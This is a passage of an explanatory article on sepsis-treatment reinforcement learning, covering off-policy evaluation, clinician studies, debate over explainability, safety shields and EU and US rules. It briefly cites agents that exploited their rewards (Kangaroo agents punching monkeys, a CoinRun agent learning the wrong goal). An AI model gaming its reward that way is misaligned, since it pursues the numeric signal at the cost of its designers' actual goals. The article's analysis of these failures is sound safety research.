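Komorowski and colleagues nevertheless described the recommendations as clinically interpretable. They had trained random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, to predict from a patient's measurements whether the policy would give each drug. The forests relied mainly on measurements that made medical sense. Jeter, Josef and colleagues objected that this analysis can't explain an individual dose (*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). In a published reply, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed, but defended the method as a way to compare the measurements the policy relies on with those doctors rely on (*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). That comparison can't show whether the policy responds to the measurements correctly, since a policy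 can rely on blood pressure, as any doctor would, and still respond to it in the wrong way.

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) uses deep reinforcement learning to replace the clusters with continuous patient measurements, which keep physiological detail that clustering discards. The paper calls its policies clinically interpretable and similar in important respects to those of physicians. This similarity makes the recommendations plausible, but a doctor still can't follow how the network reached them. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, kept the deep network and used small trees in the reward, which combines major causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines.

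### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Komorowski and colleagues couldn't let an untested policy treat patients, so they relied on off-policy evaluation. Their method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients who happened to receive the treatments that the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman and colleagues write the weight of patient $n$ as

$$w_n = \prod_{t=0}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

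where $\pi_e$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, and the product runs over all the decisions in the patient's record.

Suppose the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state, and doctors give that dose half the time. Each matching decision multiplies a patient's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, to make up for doctors choosing the dose only half as often as the policy would. Any decision that differs from the policy's multiplies the weight by zero. After five decisions, a patient whose treatment matched throughout has a weight of 32, and everyone else has a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients still have a nonzero weight.

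| Decisions | Doctors agree with the policy 50% of the time | 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 800 |
| 3 | 125 | 512 |
| 5 | 31 | 328 |
| 10 | 1 | 107 |
| 13 | 0 | 55 |

If 31 patients are left, one more death raises the estimated mortality by about three percentage points, and if only one is left, the estimate is either 0% or 100%. This is less of a problem for an insulin agent that earns a reward at every step, because an analyst can still learn from a record that matches for only part of the stay. In this sepsis design, the only reward comes at the end.

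Komorowski and colleagues reduced the variation by dividing by the total weight, which keeps the estimate between −100 and +100 but introduces some bias. They also evaluated a version of the policy that gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and shared the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions, so that every record had some weight. But a record with one dose that differed from the recommendation still counted only about 1/2,400 as much as a fully matching one, other things being equal.

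### How much the estimates can support

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, learned a similar policy with 750 clusters. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 overall. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

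One of their estimates ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others. The only patients whose care matched that policy had needed neither treatment and were healthier to begin with. The policies learned from these records also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, but the records contained almost nobody equally ill who had gone untreated, so the algorithm had no evidence that withholding treatment would be worse.

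The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for policies that chose doses at random or never treated anyone. Most of the doses these policies could recommend were small compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the patients whose doses were furthest from the recommendations were mostly those who had received large doses. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

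A rough calculation suggests that the AI Clinician's score was implausibly high. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died, so without discounting the doctors' treatment would have a value of 83.6 − 16.4 = 67.2. Its estimated value was only 56.9 because discounting shrinks a reward that arrives at the end of a stay. With the same discounting, a policy that saved every patient would score about 100 × 56.9/67.2 ≈ 84.7, and the AI policy scored 84.5. Discounting affects short stays less, so the score might instead come mostly from patients with short stays. Either way, it is a poor guide to how many lives the policy would save.

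The comparison also depended on how Komorowski and colleagues modelled the doctors. When they kept the AI policy fixed and described the doctors' behaviour with 500 different clusterings, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound for only 66.4% of the clusterings.

Jeter and colleagues noticed the same oddity in the 2018 paper's own results, where the policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. They then tried to re-create the system with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In the one patient's course they published, their version recommended no treatment for several hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. They also argued that four-hour steps hide the reason for treatment. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the summary may show normal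 pressure and a vasopressor, and the algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that Jeter's team had used a different model and different patients, and that a single patient proves little. They accepted that four-hour time steps are coarse. They also argued that the AI policy can't share the no-drug policy's bias towards healthier patients, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This answers the criticism that the AI policy scores well by leaving people untreated, but patients whose treatment matched its doses could still have been healthier in other ways.

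As evidence of safety, the reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. This threshold is low for evaluation, because at 5% agreement only one patient in 400 would receive the recommended treatment twice in a row. The reply also reports a simulation that reproduced the real mortality of 22.5% almost exactly. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the result doesn't test what would happen under different ones. The developers stressed that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to recommend doses for real patients.

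The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the agent for keeping blood pressure in a healthy range. The developers answered that treatments that improve such short-term measures sometimes reduce survival. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, have since questioned whether AI for sepsis should count every death as a failure of treatment. For some frail patients, they write, sepsis marks the natural end of life, and aggressive care may only prolong suffering. A reward of −100 for every death can't distinguish these deaths from others, although the original study excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment.

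### Policies that doctors can inspect

If 25 patients determine an estimate, doctors can read all 25 records. An analyst can also remove one patient at a time and recalculate to find which records influence the result most. Doctors can then check those records for errors or unusual reasons for treatment. Komorowski and colleagues examined Jeter's example patient in this way. They found it strange that doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours while hardly increasing the vasopressor, and suspected a reason that wasn't in the data. This kind of review can reveal a bad estimate, but it can't make up for having too few patients.

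Another approach is to make fewer recommendations. Kristine Zhang and colleagues plan only at points where doctors treated similar patients differently, which Rudin and colleagues cite as a way to simplify the states. Suppose a stay has 13 steps but doctors disagree at only three. A policy that follows standard practice at the other ten leaves only three decisions to explain. If doctors agree with it half the time at those three points, 125 of 1,000 patients remain to evaluate it on, instead of none. However, the doctors may have disagreed because of something they saw at the bedside and never recorded, in which case the patients only look similar in the data.

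*Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) starts with a readable model of what doctors already do. The new policy may choose only among the treatments that doctors most often give in each state. This makes the policy easier to read, and also easier to evaluate because more of the old records match it. It can't discover a good treatment that doctors rarely use, but Gottesman and colleagues argue that old records couldn't reliably reveal one anyway. Their result of 167 matching patients suggests that choosing common treatments isn't enough if the policy allows only one per state. They recommend letting it offer several for the doctor to choose from.

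Matsson also uses a small set of real patients as prototypes of current practice. Doctors can use these cases to see where a new policy would depart from current treatment, which a single estimate of the policy's value doesn't show. In a comparison across four diseases, including sepsis, readable models with a few summaries of the patient's history predicted doctors' choices about as well as black-box models. This supports using simple models to describe treatment, but finding the right treatment is harder than predicting which one doctors will choose.

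### What doctors did with explained recommendations

Developers often hope that explanations will help doctors decide when to follow a recommendation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how explanations affect prescriptions by asking 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe an hour's fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. Each doctor saw 16 cases, four of them for practice. Some cases showed only the patient's data. Others also showed the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how much each addition changed the prescribed dose.

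| Information added | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation did not make the advice more influential. On average, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

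The explanation was weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the centre of the assigned cluster, which shows how the patient resembles others in state 517 but not why the recommended dose is right for that state. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this explanation than against explanations in general. The experiment also measured influence on doctors rather than the quality of their decisions, since nobody knew the correct doses, so an explanation that persuaded them to accept a harmful dose would have counted as highly influential.

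Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would reject bad advice. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and prescribed before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers invented the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous by setting doses far too high or too low.

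Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes requests for a senior opinion. Doctors can therefore catch most extreme errors, but not all, and less extreme errors would probably be harder to catch. The nurse, following a script, tried to talk doctors out of their decisions but succeeded only 5% of the time.

Every recommendation in the simulated ward came with four explanations, so the rejection rates can't show whether explanations helped. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examines the eye movements of 19 of the doctors for indirect evidence. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704. Almost all of this difference came from the recommendation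 itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

One of the four explanations showed the training examples that had most influenced the recommendation. Doctors rated it 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. These examples may still help someone who has an afternoon to review a policy, even if they don't help a doctor who has to choose a dose within minutes.

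### Vasopressin and the trials

The largest recent result concerns a narrower decision. Doctors treating septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second one, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study known as OVISS, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin. The model was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and chose every hour whether to start the drug. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and other measures.

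The researchers then applied the model to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start of vasopressin (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). If mortality would otherwise be 40%, this ratio corresponds to a mortality of about 35%.

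OVISS improves on the AI Clinician's design by using hourly steps, making one yes-or-no decision and giving rewards along the way, but it is still a study of old records. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data lacked important influences on both treatment and survival, such as whether patients had received suitable antibiotics. An unrecorded factor could explain the entire association if it raised both the chance of receiving vasopressin and the risk of the outcome by 46%. A combined analysis of randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a margin of error that includes the possibility of no benefit. Those trials did not test the model's timing, so they don't rule out a larger effect from starting at the right moment.

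Murray and colleagues also question the reward. It subtracts 20 points for a death and adds one for a reduction in norepinephrine, so 20 hourly reductions could offset a death. Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated their analysis with equal weights for all parts of the reward, but this made survival count for less. They also calculated Shapley values to show which measurements influenced the model when it recommended vasopressin. Those values can show that a patient's norepinephrine dose influenced a recommendation, but not that the reward places too much value on lowering the dose.

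It remains unclear whether doctors need the model. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared it with short rules, such as starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7. Murray and colleagues consider these rules clinically irrelevant because they start treatment so late. Current guidelines mention doses of 0.25 to 0.5, and a fairer comparison would use a threshold of 0.25 or start within six hours. Since the model starts vasopressin in 87% of patients, an early threshold that a doctor could remember might recommend much the same treatment. In *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that OVISS doesn't establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

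Studies of the AI Clinician have moved from old records to current patients, but they are designed mainly to check how it works in practice. Imperial College London's protocol for the first, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, describes an observational study in four British intensive-care units to confirm that the software is reliable. According to Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty doctors reviewed the software's recommendations, which did not affect patients' care. The next study is to run the system in real time at the bedside, again in four units. The case that it would save lives still depends on the retrospective estimates.

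A randomised trial is testing two short rules for when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes the trial, which takes place in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Under one rule, doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute. Under the other, they wait until it reaches 0.4. Each hospital switches between the rules over time, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial doesn't test the OVISS model, but it can show whether starting vasopressin earlier reduces deaths, without estimating what would have happened from other doctors' decisions.

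## Whether high-stakes use requires explanations

A randomised trial could show that a sepsis treatment policy saves lives without showing why it chooses a particular dose. Researchers disagree about whether that evidence would be enough for doctors to use the policy, or whether someone would also have to be able to explain its decisions.

### The argument for a requirement

The case for requiring explanations rests on five premises:

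1. Errors are costly, and some can't be undone.
2. The reward may misstate what people want.
3. Tests can't cover every state the agent may reach.
4. People must be able to contest or override decisions.
5. Explanations help people find faults that tests miss and decide when to object.

Misstated objectives are a bigger problem for agents than for classifiers, because a classifier learns from known right answers, while an agent learns from a reward, which is a designer's attempt to express a goal in numbers. For example, the Kangaroo agents that stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys were doing what their reward encouraged.

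Gaps in testing also matter more because an agent's own actions help determine which states it encounters. Even without that complication, tests can easily miss rare failures. A policy that fails in 0.3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent test episodes without failing ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). After 1,000 episodes without a failure, testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Among 100,000 patients, there could still be up to 300 failures, or more if the patients differ from the test cases.

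The harm caused by errors doesn't always support the argument for requiring explanations. One wrong action can ruin an episode, but an agent that gives slightly too little insulin can often correct the dose at the next step.

A long series of decisions is harder to contest than a single one. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance or jobs without knowing the reasons. Someone refused a loan can ask about that one refusal, but nobody can review every dose from a pump that adjusts its output every few minutes, so a patient would have to contest the pattern of doses or the policy behind it. Overriding the agent that controls the pump is also harder, because a doctor who changes one dose changes the state the agent responds to next.

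The premise about explanations is the most disputed. A false explanation could hide a fault, and a true one could leave it out.

### Rudin's rule

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that high-stakes decisions need transparency but argues that post hoc explanations can't reliably provide it. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where.

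Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so the simple model could approximate the scores using race even if COMPAS does not.

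COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). Yet three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS in data from one Florida county. A judge reading those rules can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime and can take it into account. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

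Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Under a weaker proposal, organisations could deploy black boxes but would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from building useful systems.

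The evidence for these proposals comes from prediction tasks rather than control tasks. Rudin worked on applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance and found none that needed a black-box model. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

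### Who has to prove what

Rudin puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use a black box, but for a reinforcement learning policy that burden may be impossible to meet. Rudin and colleagues wanted a simple test that would show in advance whether a good readable policy exists, but nobody has one. The Rashomon argument is weaker where one error can ruin an episode. Solvers such as OMDT can prove that a decision tree is the best possible for its size, but only in small tasks with known transition probabilities. If developers had to prove that no readable policy of any kind would do as well, the rule would exclude almost every deep policy, including those that no readable policy can match.

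If critics had the burden of finding a readable policy, developers would have little reason to look for one, and critics often lack the simulator or patient records they would need.

Failing to find an interpretable policy that works is also weak evidence that none exists. SYMPOL's small trees failed at LunarLander, but pruning a larger tree produced a small one that succeeded in a version with continuous thrust. A developer who had tried only SYMPOL could have reported in good faith that small trees can't land the craft.

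Rudin's weaker proposal suits this situation better. Developers would report which readable policies they tried, with each one's size and return, so that outsiders could judge whether the search was serious. Comparing policies still requires trustworthy performance estimates, which old sepsis records don't provide. But if developers can't show from those records that a network treats patients better than a short rule does, they have no demonstrated benefit to weigh against the loss of readability.

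### Evidence of reliability instead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that medicine has never required this kind of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Plausible theories have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London would ask for evidence that a system is reliable at a specific task, and would restrict its use to that task.

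Unlike aspirin, which is the same substance in every patient, a policy can respond sensibly to common states and badly to rare ones, and good average results may hide this. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One system produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, but a hospital that sent such patients home because of it would have endangered them. The researchers worried that a neural network might have learned the same thing without anyone noticing.

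London's argument still holds after this example if "reliable" means that the decisions lead to good outcomes, rather than that the predictions match old records. A trial that sent patients with asthma home would have exposed the error, but it would have put those patients in grave danger. Even someone who thinks a trial should settle whether to use a policy therefore has a reason to inspect the policy first.

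*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision. There are often more direct ways to achieve those aims. For example, an analyst can check whether an insulin policy works equally well for old and young patients by comparing how often each group's blood sugar stays in range. Reading the policy might even mislead the analyst, because a decision tree that doesn't use age can still treat old people worse through features correlated with age.

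Direct measurement is better than reading the policy when people know what to measure. Reading the policy can help when they don't, as it did with the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle. But experiments can also reveal such faults, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun and discovered that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) conclude that current explanation methods can't assure a doctor that an individual decision is right, and they recommend thorough validation instead. They discuss a heat map that highlights part of a chest X-ray. The highlighted region contains both signs of disease and irrelevant detail, and the map doesn't show which of them the model used. A doctor is likely to assume that the model used whatever the doctor would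 have looked for.

Rudin could accept nearly all of this argument, since it is directed against post hoc explanations. Rudin treats it as a reason to build readable models, while Ghassemi and colleagues treat it as a reason to test models more thoroughly. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases. Auditors have time to check whether an apparent pattern is real, but doctors at the bedside usually don't. In the AI Clinician experiment, adding an explanation did not increase the advice's influence on prescriptions. A law could reasonably require developers to give auditors access to a policy without requiring a heat map with every dose recommendation.

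### Trials and proofs

A randomised trial tests the whole policy in the states the policy brings about, which avoids the main weakness of estimates from old records. But trials are large and slow. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. Even a trial that size could miss a rare failure, and its result may not apply after the developer retrains the policy or a hospital with different patients adopts it.

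Formal verification can cover rare states. Bastani and colleagues, for example, used a solver to find a position from which a decision tree that had played 50 perfect games of Pong would lose. But a proof covers only the property someone has specified, and it applies to a mathematical model of the environment. If the model omits something important, the real system can fail in a way the proof ruled out.

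### Shields

A developer who can't verify a network may still be able to limit what it does. A shield is a separate program that checks the possible actions at each step and blocks those that are too dangerous. The network chooses among the rest. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the danger from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not happen. The risk of an action is

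$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s')$$

where $\text{risk}(s')$ is the probability of a violation from the next state $s'$ if the agent takes the safest available actions from then on. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$ that the user sets. If every action exceeds the threshold, it permits only the least risky.

Most shields are large tables, which people find about as hard to understand as a neural network. Rieder and colleagues turn theirs into a series of small trees. In one example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the driver asks why the car can't keep its speed. One tree classifies the state as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. Another tree shows that braking is the only safe action when the obstacle is less than 5 metres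 away. A diagram of possible futures shows that keeping its speed would take the car to position 5, where even braking could not prevent a collision.

The researchers measured the size of the trees in nodes:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | Tree that classifies states | Trees that list safe actions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
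| Three-lane highway, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three-lane highway, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Splitting the explanation helped most in the hardest task, where a single tree had 555 nodes. In the fixed-speed task, one tree was already small enough to read. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

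These trees explain exactly why the shield blocks an action, because they reproduce the shield's own classifications, but they don't explain why the network prefers one permitted action to another. That may not matter to an operator whose main concern is a collision. It matters more if the reward is wrong in a way the safety rule doesn't cover. For example, a car might keep its distance but never reach its exit.

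Small permitted risks can also add up. In a frozen lake task, Rieder and colleagues set the shield's risk threshold at 7.5%. The risk calculated for each action assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, but at the next step the network may choose another risky action that the shield permits. An agent that took ten avoidable 5% risks would fall through the ice in about 40% of episodes ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). The highway shields avoid this problem by allowing no risk.

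All these guarantees depend on the model of the environment. A highway shield needs a model of how cars move, and engineers can describe that motion well. An insulin shield would need a model of how a particular patient's glucose responds to a dose. For sepsis, nobody has a model accurate enough to determine which doses are safe, so a shield could enforce accepted dose limits but could not guarantee that the patient would be unharmed.

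### Fusion control without an explanation

A tokamak is a machine that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to produce energy by nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. The network learned entirely in simulation, then ran on the real machine, adjusting the coils' voltages 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

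The researchers used the network without knowing how it chose each voltage. At that speed, no operator could have read an explanation before the next action. The researchers relied on a simulator based on well-understood physics, and designed the training to keep the agent away from conditions the simulator handled poorly. A conventional controller created the plasma before the network took over. Each experiment lasted a few seconds at most, and instruments measured how closely the plasma's shape and current followed their targets.

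Most of the reasons for requiring an explanation were weak in this case. A failed experiment could waste time and perhaps damage equipment, but it didn't put a patient's life at risk. The targets were physical quantities, so a mismatch between the reward and the intended goal was less likely. The researchers could repeat the experiment, and no member of the public had a decision to contest. They accepted an unexplained controller for research on one machine, but that doesn't mean it would be acceptable in a power station. A sudden loss of control can damage a larger tokamak, so its operators would have reason to ask for more evidence about rare failures.

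Sepsis treatment differs from the Lausanne case on almost every point. Errors can kill, researchers disagree about what the reward should be, the available models are poor, and patients and families may want to know the reasons for a decision. The methods that made an explanation unnecessary in Lausanne aren't available in intensive care.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and certain products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and known risks, but they must cover features that help explain the output only "where applicable".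 The article therefore doesn't require a readable model or a particular kind of explanation.

Article 14 of the European Commission's text requires that human supervisors be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Stopping safely is harder for an agent in the middle of a task than for a classifier. For example, stopping an insulin pump is safe only if something else takes over in time.

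Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It also lets the European Commission limit these duties for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the main elements of the decision and the role the AI system played. The right covers only Annex III systems, so it would not cover a sepsis system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right also excludes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

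Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the 2026 regulation did not postpone it. Its practical effect is uncertain for now because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, including for contracts and consent, but even then people can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision, according to the text in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. If a doctor genuinely chooses the dose after seeing a recommendation, the decision isn't solely automated,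 so Article 22 doesn't apply.

A separate part of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns an Austrian phone company that used an automated credit check to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the process used and how. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", which comes close to a legal demand for faithfulness. It could show how different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, so a company could not satisfy the law merely by publishing a large decision tree, even though a tree is supposed to be readable.

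The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, but talks with the European Parliament have to wait until Parliament agrees its own. An earlier draft from the governments had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, according to the campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

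### What US guidance requires

In the United States, software that doctors can check for themselves may avoid regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives guidance on the 2016 law that created this exemption. One condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Developers of black-box software that fails this condition can still seek to market it as a device, which generally means giving the regulator evidence that it is safe and effective.

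The National Law Review reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the regulator will also consider time pressure and the level of automation when it decides whether a professional can really review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis policy might therefore count as a device even if its developers published every rule, because a doctor with minutes to choose a dose may have no time to read them.
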